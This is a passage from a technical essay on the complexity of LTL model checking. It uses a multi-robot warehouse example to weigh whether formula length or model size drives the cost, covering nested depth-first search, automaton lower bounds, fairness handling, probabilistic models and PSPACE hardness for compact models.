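The model violates the formula exactly when the product has an accepting state that is reachable from the start and lies on a cycle. The classical way to find such a state is Tarjan's algorithm, which divides the graph into strongly connected components, the maximal groups of states that can all reach one another. It takes linear time but has to keep numbers for each state in random-access memory, about N log N bits for a graph with N states. Courcoubetis and colleagues replaced it with two depth-first searches that need only a mark for each state, or about N bits if the program can assign each state its own position in a bit array.

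A depth-first search follows one path until it finds no new states, then backs up and tries the next unexplored arrow. The outer search explores the product from its initial states and lists the accepting states in the order it backs out of them. For each accepting state in this order, the inner search looks for a path from that state back to itself. It marks every state it visits and keeps the marks when it moves on to the next accepting state, so it never enters the same state twice. The two searches together therefore visit each state at most twice. If the inner search cleared its marks for each accepting state, the warehouse product could require more than 10 billion visits in the worst case.

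The marks can be kept between inner searches because the order of the list prevents an earlier search from marking a state on the cycle that a later one needs. Suppose that g is the first accepting state on the list that lies on a cycle, and that the inner search from an earlier accepting state f has marked part of that cycle. Then a path leads from f to g, yet the outer search backed out of f before g. This is possible only if the path passes through a state that the outer search had entered before f and not yet left. Such a state can reach f, so f also lies on a cycle, which contradicts the choice of g as the first accepting state on the list that does.

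Courcoubetis and colleagues also describe a version that interleaves the searches, starting the inner one as soon as the outer one has finished with an accepting state. This version needs a second set of marks, but it can produce a counterexample because one stack contains the path to the accepting state and the other contains the cycle. For the six-robot product, two bits per state need less than half a megabyte. The checker can generate product states as it reaches them, so it doesn't have to build the model's whole graph first.

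These figures assume that no two states share a position in the array. With an ordinary hash function, two states may collide, and the search will then skip one of them as already visited. It may miss an error as a result, but it will never report a false one. Courcoubetis and colleagues therefore describe the hashed version as closer to a systematic debugging tool than to a verification tool. Holzmann (1993) describes a later algorithm that also takes the same time as Tarjan's with less memory, and works with this kind of hashing.

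### The price of a larger model or a longer formula

Doubling the model's states and transitions at most doubles the product and the bound on the running time. Adding one subformula can have the same effect, because it adds one yes-or-no entry to every set. Up to the constant in the exponent, adding one symbol to the formula therefore increases the worst-case running time as much as doubling the size of the model. The table shows the 885,735 states of the six-robot warehouse multiplied by 2^n for formulas of different lengths.

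| Formula length | Factor due to the formula | States × factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 28 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 907 million |
| 15 | 32,768 | 29 billion |
| 20 | about 1 million | 929 billion |

By this measure, a 5-symbol formula adds little computation, while a 20-symbol formula adds as much as making the model a million times larger. The argument from short formulas therefore holds only if the formulas are very short or the automata are much smaller than the bound.

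What an additional operator really costs depends on where it goes. Writing F F p instead of F p changes nothing, because the two formulas are equivalent. Emerson and Lei (1985), in *Modalities for Model Checking*, point out a case where extra operators make the problem easier. Deciding whether some run visits n given kinds of state at least once each is NP-hard, while deciding whether some run visits each kind infinitely often takes linear time. In LTL, the two conditions are

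F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ and GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ.

An automaton for the formula with F alone needs a separate state for each set of propositions that may already have occurred, which makes 2^n states for n propositions. An automaton for the formula with GF can check for p₁, then p₂ and so on, and start again after pₙ, which takes about n states. With n = 10, the F formula has 29 symbols and needs 1,024 states, while the GF formula has 39 symbols and needs about 10.

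### The claim in the terms of complexity theory

The bound |M| · 2^O(|φ|) makes explicit LTL model checking fixed-parameter tractable in the formula's length. That alone does not make the algorithm practical, because fixed-parameter tractability allows any computable function of the parameter. For example, the 1984 proof that every LTL formula has an automaton built the automaton piece by piece from the formula's structure, with a complementation for each negation. According to Vardi, the resulting bound is a tower of exponentials whose height has no fixed limit. Model checking with that translation would still be fixed-parameter tractable, but it could be impractical even for short formulas. The practical argument depends on later constructions, which need only a single exponential.

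When the formula is fixed, its automaton has a constant number of states, so the problem becomes a question about paths in the model. We can now prove that program complexity is NL-complete.

The guessing algorithm from the PSPACE proof also shows membership in NL when the formula is fixed. Its memory is proportional to |φ| + log|M|, and only log|M| then grows. The algorithm detects violations, while model checking must determine that there are none, but NL is closed under swapping "yes" and "no" answers, by a theorem of Immerman and Szelepcsényi.

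Model checking is NL-hard even for the fixed three-symbol formula G ¬p. The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether node t is reachable from node s in a directed graph. The graph becomes a model in which s is the only initial state, p is true only at t, and every node has an arrow to itself so that runs never get stuck. This model satisfies G ¬p exactly when t is unreachable from s.

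This result also reduces the memory needed when the product is built from the components of a concurrent program. Bernholtz and colleagues note that the search then needs space polynomial in the size of the components, even though the graph may be exponentially larger. Like the space-saving algorithm for PSPACE, the search uses less memory but takes more time.

### The dispute with branching time

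The 1985 argument was part of a dispute about which kind of temporal logic to use. Branching-time logics can express that a state has several possible futures, using the path quantifiers A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"). In CTL, one such logic, every temporal operator comes directly after a path quantifier. For example, the CTL formula AG EF parked, which has no equivalent in LTL, means that from every reachable state of the warehouse it is possible to get back to a state where all robots are parked.

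Supporters of branching time had a strong argument from complexity. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla had given an algorithm for CTL that was linear in the size of both the model and the formula, while Sistla and Clarke had shown in 1982 that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. Supporters of linear time could answer that CTL cannot express some common fairness assumptions.

Lichtenstein and Pnueli's algorithm weakened the complexity argument. It combines the model with a tableau, a graph built from the formula in much the same way as the automaton above. Emerson and Lei report Lichtenstein and Pnueli's view that what matters in practice is the running time's low polynomial growth in the size of the structure. On this view, linear-time logic is at least as good as branching-time logic for model checking and may be better, since it can handle fairness. Vardi and Wolper obtained roughly the same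 complexity with automata in 1986, and the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science gave their paper its Test-of-Time Award in 2006.

Emerson and Lei give the running time of the 1985 algorithm as |M|² times an exponential in the formula. They cite an unpublished manuscript from July 1984, because the paper had not yet appeared. Later, Clarke, Grumberg and Hamaguchi, in *Another Look at LTL Model Checking*, describe the algorithm as linear in the size of the model, and Vardi also cites the 1985 paper for the linear bound. Lichtenstein and Pnueli most likely improved the algorithm or its analysis before publication. With the quadratic bound, six robots would turn fewer than a million states into about 780 billion steps, so the algorithm would have been slow on the input that the argument assumes to be large.

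Emerson and Lei did not dispute that an exponential in the formula could be acceptable, but argued that branching time would then get the same benefit. The logic CTL* allows any LTL formula after a path quantifier and includes both LTL and CTL. They showed how to turn any LTL model checker into one for CTL* with the same order of complexity. The CTL* checker starts with the subformulas formed by the innermost path quantifiers and uses the LTL checker to find the states where each one holds. It labels those states with a new proposition, replaces the subformula with that proposition, and continues outward. For AG EF parked, it first marks every state from which the robots can all get back to their parking places, then checks that every reachable state is marked. It calls the LTL checker at most once for each path quantifier. Emerson and Lei concluded that nobody has a reason to restrict themselves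 to linear time.

They also removed much of LTL's advantage on fairness by extending CTL with a fairness assumption that restricts the path quantifiers to fair runs. Their algorithm for this extension is still linear in the model. It is also linear in the specification if the fairness assumption is in a certain normal form, and they show that most kinds of fairness used in practice can be written in this form without growing much. For arbitrary Boolean combinations of "infinitely often" and "almost always", the problem is NP-complete. They thought the real question was which temporal formulas a logic should allow after a path quantifier.

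Bernholtz and colleagues later proved that CTL model checking, like LTL model checking, is NL-complete when the formula is fixed. Linear and branching time are therefore equally hard when complexity is measured by the size of the model alone. They differ in how complexity depends on the formula, and the practical importance of that difference depends on how long formulas are.

The 1985 argument led to few tools at first. Clarke and colleagues wrote in 1994 that people had built very few LTL model checkers because the algorithms seemed much harder to implement than those for CTL, and that they knew of no experiments comparing the two. They ran their own comparison by translating LTL formulas into additional components for SMV, a symbolic model checker for CTL. Their examples included a distributed mutual exclusion circuit and a synchronous arbiter, which decides which of several devices may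 use a shared resource. On these examples, LTL took at most twice as much time and memory as CTL.

This is good evidence that the PSPACE bound need not matter for ordinary requirements, but it comes from a few standard examples. Clarke and colleagues chose specifications that both logics can express so that the comparison would be fair. This excluded formulas that only LTL can express, some of which may be harder. They conclude that LTL model checking can be efficient if the specifications are "not excessively complicated".

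### What the argument depends on

The argument depends on formulas being short, and splitting a conjunction into separate checks helps keep them short. An engineer cannot split off an assumption this way. In the first section's formula with a fairness assumption, the assumption is on the left of an implication, and checking the two sides separately is not equivalent to checking the implication. Adding the assumption raises the worst-case factor from 32 to 32,768.

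The argument also requires the automata to be small, which is a separate condition from the formulas being short. The examples with F and GF show that a longer formula can have a much smaller automaton, so length alone predicts automaton size poorly. The size of the automata for real specifications has to be measured, which a user can do before working with the model because the translation uses only the formula.

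Finally, the checker must be able to explore the model's graph. Bernholtz and colleagues caution that even linear complexity can be excessive, especially in memory use, when the graph comes from a concurrent program. With ten robots, the response formula's two-state automaton gives a product of at most 15 billion states, and marking visited states at two bits each fits in 3.7 gigabytes. With 20 robots, the formula and automaton are the same, but the marks could take about 20 billion gigabytes.

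## The view that formulas do grow large and their cost is real

The response formula with one fairness assumption has 15 symbols. A requirement about the whole warehouse may need that assumption for every robot, for example if a truck can leave only after all ten robots have brought it a box. Ten 9-symbol assumptions joined to a response requirement make a formula of 105 symbols, and 2^105 is about 4 × 10^31.

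A formula can reach this length without being complicated, since the ten assumptions differ only in the robot they name. The case that the exponential in formula size matters therefore rests on whether lists of simple conditions take a lot of time or memory to check. Answering this requires lower bounds on the size of automata, because many automata are far smaller than the upper bound allows.

### Simple formulas that need large automata

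The 2^n-state Büchi automaton described earlier for F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ is the smallest possible. Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński prove this with a short pigeonhole argument in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*.

For each set S of propositions, take the sequence whose first label contains exactly the propositions in S, whose second label contains all the others, and whose later labels are empty. Every proposition occurs, so the automaton accepts. Choose an accepting run and note its state after the first label. Suppose two different sets S and T give the same state, and some proposition p is in T but not in S. The automaton can then read the first label of S's sequence and continue as it did on T's sequence. It therefore accepts a sequence in which p never occurs, which is a contradiction. So the 2^n sets need 2^n different states.

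A slightly richer condition raises the base from 2 to 3. The formula F(pᵢ ∧ F qᵢ) means that pᵢ occurs and qᵢ occurs at the same time or later. Each such condition has three stages: pᵢ has not occurred, pᵢ has occurred and qᵢ is still to come, or both have occurred in order. For n conditions with different propositions, the smallest automaton has 3^n states. The same holds for F(pᵢ ∧ X pᵢ), which means that pᵢ holds twice in a row. The paper's abstract gives the 3^n result for F(pᵢ ∧ F pᵢ), but this is a misprint. F includes the present moment, so this formula is equivalent to F pᵢ, and n such conditions need only 2^n states. The theorems in the body have the correct formulas.

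| Formula | States in the smallest Büchi automaton | For n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ | 2^n | 1,024 |
| F(p₁ ∧ X p₁) ∧ … ∧ F(pₙ ∧ X pₙ) | 3^n | 59,049 |
| F(p₁ ∧ F q₁) ∧ … ∧ F(pₙ ∧ F qₙ) | 3^n | 59,049 |
| GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₙ | n + 1 | 11 |
| FG p₁ ∨ … ∨ FG pₙ | n + 1 | 11 |

The GF conditions add few states to the automaton because no finite stretch of a run affects whether they hold. The automaton need not track p₂ until p₁ has occurred, since p₂ has to occur again anyway. Duret-Lutz draws the case n = 2 in two ways in *LTL Translation Improvements in Spot*. The automaton needs only one state if it has two acceptance conditions on its transitions, but three if it has a single acceptance condition on its states.

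A small automaton can still take a long time to find. Cichoń and colleagues tested two translation programs, LTL2BA and Spot. For 11 conditions of the form GF pᵢ, LTL2BA needed more than three hours, although the smallest automaton has 12 states. Spot crashed at 19 conditions. Duret-Lutz later improved Spot until it could translate this family and three others, for every n up to 20, in less than 15 minutes altogether. It always produced the minimum number of states. The slowness therefore came from the programs, whereas the 2^n and 3^n lower bounds apply to every translation into Büchi automata.

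Shallow nesting does not keep automata small, since F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ has a large automaton without nesting any temporal operators. Demri and Schnoebelen asked what makes LTL feasible in practice and determined the complexity of every fragment that results from restricting the operators, the number of propositions or the nesting depth. In most cases, two propositions or two levels of nesting are enough for the full worst-case complexity. Limiting both at once makes model checking NL-complete, because only finitely many formulas then differ in meaning, so the formula is in effect fixed. If F and X are the only operators and nesting is bounded, deciding whether some run satisfies the formula is NP-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. This fragment contains response requirements and fairness assumptions, but NP-complete problems are still intractable in the worst case. Demri and Schnoebelen conclude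 that few propositions and shallow nesting, the usual explanations for LTL's feasibility, are not sufficient.

### Why requirements can be separated and assumptions cannot

Even if the engineer doesn't split a long list of requirements into separate checks, the automaton stays small. The model checker negates the formula, which turns "all these requirements hold" into "at least one of them fails". The automaton can nondeterministically choose one requirement and check only whether that one fails, so its size is at most the sum of the sizes for the separate requirements. For ten response requirements, 11 states are enough: one in which the automaton waits, and one for each robot whose request may go unanswered.

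A requirement φ under assumptions ψ₁, …, ψₙ is written (ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ) → φ, and its negation is ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ψₙ ∧ ¬φ. A counterexample is therefore a single run that satisfies every assumption and violates φ. Duret-Lutz, Poitrenaud and Couvreur, in *On-the-fly Emptiness Check of Transition-based Streett Automata*, describe the result as an extra product, which combines the model with an automaton for the assumptions as well as one for ¬φ. The sizes of the model and the two automata multiply.

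The engineer could check ψ₁ → φ, ψ₂ → φ and so on separately. If one of these checks succeeds, the full implication holds, because a result that uses fewer assumptions is stronger. If they all fail, the full implication may still hold. For example, under the assumption about robot 1 alone, the model checker can report a run in which robot 2 waits forever and the truck never leaves. That run violates the assumption about robot 2, so it is not a counterexample to the full implication.

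An engineer can still keep the list short by starting without assumptions and adding one only when the reported counterexample violates it. The response requirement for robot 1 needs only the fairness assumption for robot 1, even with ten robots in the warehouse. This method does not shorten the list for the truck, because any of the ten robots can delay it.

### Keeping track of ten assumptions

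Suppose first that the ten assumptions are themselves response properties, G(aᵢ → F bᵢ), such as "the charging station eventually answers every call from robot i". Each one has a two-state automaton that records whether a call is outstanding, so ten assumptions give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of states.

No Büchi automaton for this property can have fewer states, by the same pigeonhole argument. For each set of robots, there is a sequence in which exactly those robots call at the first step, all of them get answers at the next, and nothing happens afterwards. If two different sets led to the same state after the first step, the automaton would also accept a sequence in which some robot calls and never gets an answer.

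Strong fairness assumptions have the form GF eᵢ → GF oᵢ: if an event is possible infinitely often (eᵢ), it occurs infinitely often (oᵢ). Duret-Lutz and colleagues report that direct constructions for n of these give 3^n or 3^n + 1 states, even with several acceptance conditions on the transitions. They describe a better one with 2^n + 1 states, which works in two phases:

1. In the first phase the automaton has a single state and reads any finite part of the run without recording anything. At some point it guesses that every eᵢ that occurs only finitely often has occurred for the last time.
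2. In the second phase it keeps a set of pending assumptions. It adds i to the set when eᵢ occurs and removes i when oᵢ occurs. The run is accepting if each i is absent from the set infinitely often.

The guess is necessary because an assumption also holds if eᵢ stops occurring. Without the first phase, i would stay in the set forever if no oᵢ followed the last eᵢ, and the automaton would wrongly reject the run.

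For ten assumptions, this construction needs 1,025 states, compared with about 59,000 for the direct ones. No construction can avoid exponential growth entirely. *Exponential Determinization for ω-Automata with Strong-Fairness Acceptance Condition* (Safra, 1992) describes the blow-up from strong fairness to simpler acceptance conditions, such as Büchi's, as inherent. Combining the 1,025 states with the two-state automaton for the negated response formula gives 2,050 combinations. That factor is far below the 2^105 in the general bound, but with 7.4 billion model states, the product could still have 15 trillion states, a thousand times the 15 billion without the assumptions.

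The product may also stay well below this limit if the model already contains the information that the automaton records. Suppose we assume G(requestᵢ → F grantᵢ) for all ten robots, meaning that every robot waiting at the corridor eventually gets in. The automaton then records which robots were waiting one step earlier. Only one robot moves at a time, so the current state of the warehouse and the last robot to move determine which robots those were. Each model state can therefore occur with at most 10 of the 1,024 combinations.

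Assumptions of the form F grantᵢ, "robot i gets through the corridor at least once", enlarge the product more. When all ten robots are parked, any subset of them may already have been through, so that one model state can occur with all 1,024 combinations. The assumptions multiply the product this way only when they depend on history that the model does not store. Even then, a symbolic model checker can represent the combinations with ten extra bits instead of listing them.

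### Handling fairness in the search

The usual reply to the argument from fairness is that fairness does not have to be in the formula. A model checker can account for it directly when searching for a counterexample, often with very little extra computation.

Weak fairness assumptions do not have to enlarge the search. Weak fairness requires that if an event is possible (e) at every moment from some point on, it occurs (o) infinitely often, which is written FG e → GF o. In the warehouse, this rules out runs in which a parked robot never moves again. Duret-Lutz and colleagues note that the formula is equivalent to GF(¬e ∨ o), a single "infinitely often" condition. A one-state automaton with n acceptance conditions on its transitions expresses n such assumptions, so the model checker can attach the conditions to the model's transitions without adding any states. With a search that handles several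 acceptance conditions at once, the bound on the running time does not depend on n.

Strong fairness needs a different acceptance condition. A Streett automaton has pairs of transition sets, and an accepting run that uses the first set of a pair infinitely often must also use the second infinitely often. Each pair can express one assumption of the form GF e → GF o, so one state is again enough for n assumptions.

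The search then handles the pairs by dividing the product into strongly connected components and checking which events occur in each. If oᵢ occurs in a component whenever eᵢ does, for every i, a run that repeatedly takes every transition in the component satisfies all the assumptions. If some eᵢ occurs there without oᵢ, a fair run cannot use eᵢ infinitely often, so the algorithm searches the component again without the transitions with eᵢ, which may split it into smaller components. Each repetition deals with at least one more pair, so the running time grows by a factor of about n instead of 2^O(n). For ten robots, the product stays at 15 billion states, and the search may have to go through parts of it about 11 times.

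The idea is old. Lichtenstein and Pnueli handled fairness by examining strongly connected components, and *Model checking with strong fairness* (2006) does the same for symbolic model checking.

This reply handles the ten fairness assumptions only because they can be written as Streett conditions. A Streett condition can require that events recur, but it cannot record whether a particular call is still outstanding. Response assumptions therefore still need two states each, unless the model already stores that information. Emerson and Lei's NP-completeness result for arbitrary fairness conditions also limits how far the reply extends.

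### Moving an assumption into the model

An engineer can also build the assumption into the model, which makes the formula short again. Malinen and Luukkainen (2003), in *Fairness in automata theoretic model checking*, do this with monitors, small automata that run alongside the system and accept only its fair runs. Their monitor for strong fairness has a three-state component for each process:

- State 0 is neutral, and the component can stay there for any length of time.
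- The component may enter state 1 when the process is unable to act, as a guess that it will never be able to act again. It can continue only as long as the guess remains correct.
- The component can enter state 2 when the process acts.

States 1 and 2 are accepting. If a process is able to act infinitely often but acts only finitely often, its component cannot keep visiting an accepting state, so the monitor rejects the run.

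For ten robots, the formula shrinks from 105 symbols to 5, but the combined monitor has 3^10 = 59,049 states, so the explicit size of the model may grow by up to that factor. Malinen and Luukkainen note that a monitor multiplies both the memory and the time for the search. The model's description hardly changes, gaining only 30 local states. Weak fairness again adds fewer states, since a single monitor with 11 states can check the ten robots in turn.

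The modeller therefore partly decides whether the formula or the model looks like the difficult input. For the same verification task, putting the ten assumptions in the formula gives a long formula and a model of 7.4 billion states, while putting them in the monitor gives a short formula and a model that may be thousands of times larger. The number of symbols in a specification doesn't reflect the extra computation required by assumptions that engineers have placed in the model.

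Some changes to the model add fewer states because they assume more. For example, the modeller could add a rule that robots take turns in the corridor. The state must then include whose turn it is, which multiplies the number of states by at most 10. No robot can overtake another indefinitely, so the fairness assumptions become unnecessary. However, the result applies only to warehouses that use this rule, while the version with fairness assumptions covers every fair way of scheduling the robots.

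### When the model is probabilistic

A formula can be much harder to check if the model contains probabilities. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis study two kinds of model in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*. In a Markov chain, every step is random, with fixed probabilities. In a Markov decision process, which they call a concurrent Markov chain, the next step is random in some states, and a scheduler chooses it in others. A Markov chain is correct if its runs satisfy the formula with probability 1. A Markov decision process is correct if this holds for every possible scheduler.

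If the warehouse picks the next robot at random from those that can move, it is a Markov chain. Robot 1 then enters the corridor infinitely often with probability 1, so the response requirement needs no fairness assumption. If a scheduler picks the robot and only events such as the robot dropping its box are random, the warehouse is a Markov decision process, and robot 1 can starve again.

For Markov chains, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is without probabilities. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis give an algorithm that takes time proportional to |M| · 2^|φ|. It removes the temporal operators one at a time, starting with the innermost. For an operator α U β, it finds the states from which α U β holds with probability 1, those from which it holds with probability 0, and the remaining, uncertain states. It splits each uncertain state into two copies, one for the runs on which α U β will hold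 and one for the rest, and adjusts the transition probabilities to match. It then replaces α U β in the formula with a new proposition. Each removal at most doubles the graph, and once all the temporal operators are gone, the algorithm only has to check the remaining formula in the initial states.

This doesn't carry over to Markov decision processes, because the probability that α U β holds depends on the scheduler's later choices. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis use automata for this case, where the automata's nondeterminism becomes a problem.

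Suppose a device flips a fair coin at every step, and an automaton guesses each result in advance and continues only if it was right. For every sequence of flips, some sequence of guesses is correct, so the automaton accepts every sequence and the probability of acceptance is 1. But in the product, each guess has to come before the flip. Any rule for guessing is right ten times in a row with probability 1/1,024, and right forever with probability 0. An algorithm that let the scheduler make the guesses would therefore calculate 0 instead of 1. Ordinary model checking doesn't have this problem, because it searches for a single run and can choose the flips and the guesses together.

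A deterministic automaton avoids the problem because it makes no guesses, but deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show that an "almost" deterministic Büchi automaton is sufficient. The current name for these automata is limit-deterministic, as used in Sickert's *A Unified Translation of Linear Temporal Logic to ω-Automata* (2019). Such an automaton can guess at the start of a run but must be deterministic after it reaches an accepting state. This is enough because the scheduler can delay the guess until the run enters a part of the graph where the outcome is certain.

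Removing the other guesses can make the automaton exponentially larger again. A Büchi automaton with m states becomes an almost deterministic one with 2^O(m) states, and m may already be exponential in the size of the formula. The total time is |M|² · 2^(2^O(|φ|)). Ignoring constants, each extra symbol in the formula squares the second factor, whereas in ordinary model checking it doubles the worst-case factor. A formula of 5 symbols has a factor of 2^32, or about 4 billion, and one of 6 symbols has a factor of 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19.

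Courcoubetis and Yannakakis also prove that the problem is complete for double exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid the second exponential in general. This lower bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ PSPACE. Their proof encodes a Turing machine with 2^n tape cells in a model and a formula, each of size proportional to n.

In the encoding, the scheduler writes out the machine's configurations cell by cell, giving each cell an n-bit address. An address is then chosen at random, and the formula requires the scheduler to repeat that cell's contents correctly. Because the scheduler cannot predict the address, it cannot falsify the record forever without being caught. Random testing lets a formula of length proportional to n check 2^n cells, whereas in the earlier PSPACE proof the formula had to be as long as the tape.

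Courcoubetis and Yannakakis remark that programs tend to be large and specifications short, so the argument from short formulas also applies here, although the formulas must be much shorter for it to hold. Many common formulas also avoid the second exponential. For example, the two-state automaton for G(request → F grant) and the 1,024-state automaton for ten response assumptions are already deterministic.

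## The view that the model is the hard input

In the arguments so far about short and long formulas, the size of the model means its explicit size. If it instead means the size of the description that an engineer writes, the standard algorithm's worst-case running time is exponential in the size of both inputs.

Demri and colleagues agree with Lichtenstein and Pnueli that formulas are small and models are huge, but draw the opposite conclusion. They regard the model as the practical source of intractability, because its description is usually exponentially shorter than |M|. De Haan and Szeider (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Symbolic Model Checking of Temporal Logics*, call state explosion a major obstacle to useful techniques, citing 2001 work by Edmund Clarke and others on progress against it.

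### From six robots to twenty

The response formula and its two-state automaton stay the same as the warehouse grows. The table gives the memory needed to mark product states at two bits each and the time needed to visit each state once at 10 million states per second. Both columns use the maximum of two product states per model state.

| Robots | Local states in the description | States in the graph | Memory for marks | Time |
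|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 885,735 | 0.4 megabytes | 0.2 seconds |
| 8 | 80 | 81 million | 41 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 100 | 7.4 billion | 3.7 gigabytes | 25 minutes |
| 12 | 120 | 659 billion | 330 gigabytes | 1.5 days |
| 15 | 150 | 5.5 × 10^14 | 275 terabytes | 3.5 years |
| 20 | 200 | 3.9 × 10^19 | 20 billion gigabytes | 250,000 years |

The description grows by a factor of 3.3 from the first row to the last, while the graph grows by a factor of 44 trillion. A computer with ten times the speed and memory could handle about one more robot.

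Each new robot multiplies the size of the graph by about 9.5, slightly more than 2^3. Up to the constant in the exponent, adding one robot therefore raises the bound about as much as adding three symbols to the formula, and going from 6 to 20 robots raises it about as much as adding 45 symbols.

These figures apply only to an algorithm that visits every state. A better algorithm might answer the question from the description without expanding it. This is easy for the warehouse, since a person can see from the rules that robot 1 may starve. We need a hardness proof for compact descriptions to find out whether some algorithm could do it for every system.

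### A two-symbol formula that is already PSPACE-hard

De Haan and Szeider describe a model using Boolean variables, and each state assigns a value to every variable. A Boolean formula over the variables' current and next values (the next values are written with a prime) determines which transitions exist. With m variables there are 2^m states, although the description may be only a few times longer than m.

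For models in this form, checking Gp is PSPACE-hard. The proof again uses a Turing machine that solves a PSPACE-complete problem in at most S tape cells. In the earlier proof, the run wrote out the tape one cell at a time, and a long LTL formula enforced the machine's rules. Here a single state contains the whole tape, so the transition relation can enforce the rules and the LTL formula can be as short as Gp.

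The small machine from the earlier proof shows how. It replaces each 1 it reads with a 0 and moves right, and when it reads a 0 it accepts and stays where it is. We need three kinds of variables:

- tᵢ is true if cell i contains a 1.
- hᵢ is true if the head is at cell i.
- y is true if the machine has accepted.

The transition relation is the conjunction of these rules, with one copy of the first two for each cell:

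tᵢ′ ↔ (tᵢ ∧ ¬hᵢ)

hᵢ′ ↔ ((hᵢ₋₁ ∧ tᵢ₋₁) ∨ (hᵢ ∧ ¬tᵢ))

y′ ↔ (y ∨ (h₁ ∧ ¬t₁) ∨ … ∨ (h_S ∧ ¬t_S))

By the first rule, a cell contains a 1 after the step if it contained a 1 before and the head was elsewhere. By the second, the head arrives at a cell from the left after reading a 1, or stays there after reading a 0. The first cell has no left neighbour, so its rule has only the second part. By the third, the machine accepts as soon as it reads a 0, and the acceptance is permanent. Let p mean "not accepting", so that p is true when y is false. On the input 1, 1, 0 the model has this run:

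| Step | t₁ t₂ t₃ | h₁ h₂ h₃ | y | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 | true |
| 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 | true |
| 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 | true |
| 3 and later | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 | false |

The run violates Gp at step 3 because the machine accepts there. A machine with more symbols and control states needs more variables per cell, but the number per cell does not depend on S. The new content of a cell still depends only on the cell and its two neighbours, so the whole relation has length proportional to S. The model satisfies Gp exactly when the machine never accepts. Since swapping "yes" and "no" does not take a problem out of PSPACE, checking Gp is PSPACE-hard.

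With 1,000 cells, the example has 2,001 variables and more than 10^602 possible states. The earlier proof needed an LTL formula of about 300,000 symbols for a tape of that length, while this proof needs a formula of two symbols.

Every state in this model has exactly one successor, so there is only one run. The hardness therefore comes from the length of the run, not from components moving in unpredictable orders, as robots do. A machine can pass through exponentially many configurations before it accepts. De Haan and Szeider also suggest that exponentially long paths cause the hardness.

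They also state the result for Gp, but the proof in the technical report of the same title, by de Haan and Szeider (2015), is less secure. It starts from quantified Boolean formulas, which put "for some" or "for all" in front of each variable. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. As printed, the proof matches the formula being true with at least one run avoiding every bad state, but Gp requires all runs to avoid them. The Turing machine proof avoids this problem because its model has only one run.

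Other work supports the result. A system like the one above, where every yes-or-no variable has its own update rule, is called a Boolean network. *Formula size game and model checking for modal substitution calculus* (2025) calls it folklore that reachability in Boolean networks is PSPACE-complete. *Branching-Time Model Checking Gap-Order Constraint Systems (Extended Version)* (2013) gives a proof for Boolean programs, which are finite-state machines whose transitions test and set yes-or-no variables. The proof turns a quantified Boolean formula into a program that can get from one control state to another exactly when the formula is true.

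### Four combinations of model and formula

With a compact model, the problem is also in PSPACE, even if the formula varies. The guessing algorithm from the earlier membership proof needs memory proportional to |φ| + log|M|. If |M| is at most exponential in the length of the description, log|M| is at most polynomial in it. *Complexity Results for Model Checking* (Cheng, 1995) proves the upper bound for any kind of description that a Turing machine can simulate in polynomial space. One example is a Petri net, which represents a system as tokens moving between places. A net with n places and at most K tokens in each can have (K + 1)^n states.

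| | Fixed formula | Varying formula |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact model | PSPACE-complete, even for Gp | PSPACE-complete |

The algorithm's linear dependence on |M| applies to the top row, and "program complexity" refers to the top left cell, which is the only easy one.

A compact description raises the memory needed from logarithmic to polynomial in the left-hand column, while in the right-hand column the problem is PSPACE-complete either way. With CTL, a compact description makes the problem harder even when the formula varies. Checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time on an explicit graph, but Cheng shows that it is PSPACE-complete for Petri nets with a bounded number of tokens, as it is for LTL. The advantage that supporters of branching time claimed from the general complexity bounds therefore disappears once the model is compact.

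The table implies that an engineer cannot remove the worst-case hardness by shortening the specification. Cutting a formula from 105 symbols to 5 can greatly reduce the work on a particular graph, but the general problem is still PSPACE-hard for formulas of two symbols, the shortest length that allows a temporal operator. Moving a fairness assumption from the formula into a monitor does not remove the hardness either, because it shortens the formula but leaves the model compact.

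The proof shows that compact descriptions of systems can encode any computation that uses polynomial memory, so no algorithm is fast on all of them unless P equals PSPACE. It does not show that every system with a compact description is hard to check.

### When there are only a few components

The hardness proof needs more and more variables as the tape grows. Real systems often have only a few components, though each may be large. If the number of components k is fixed, their product has at most about n^k states, where n is their total size, so a model checker can search it in polynomial time. But the exponent grows with k. Ten components with 1,000 states each have a total size of 10,000, but their product has 10^30 states.

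Demri and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could run in time f(k) · n^c instead, where c does not depend on k. Such algorithms exist for some graph problems whose obvious algorithm takes time n^k, such as finding k vertices that together touch every edge. Nobody knows one for certain other problems, such as finding k vertices that are all connected to each other.

They found that reachability for k components is equivalent to deciding whether a given nondeterministic Turing machine accepts while using at most k tape cells. The machine's alphabet can be as large as the input size n, so k cells can have about n^k different contents.

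To translate a machine into components, they use one component for the content of each cell, one for the control state and one for the position of the head. All components move together on a shared label that specifies the rule being applied and the position of the head. The component for the cell under the head changes as the rule requires, and the other cells keep their contents. For the machine above with three cells, this gives five components with 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 11 local states and 48 combinations. The opposite translation is also simple, because a machine can simulate the system by storing the state of each component in one cell.

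The equivalence does not depend on the details of the model. It still holds if every component is deterministic, if there are only two labels, or if components synchronize in pairs while the rest wait. In the last case, each joint step becomes a round of k + 1 handshakes that starts and ends with an additional controller.

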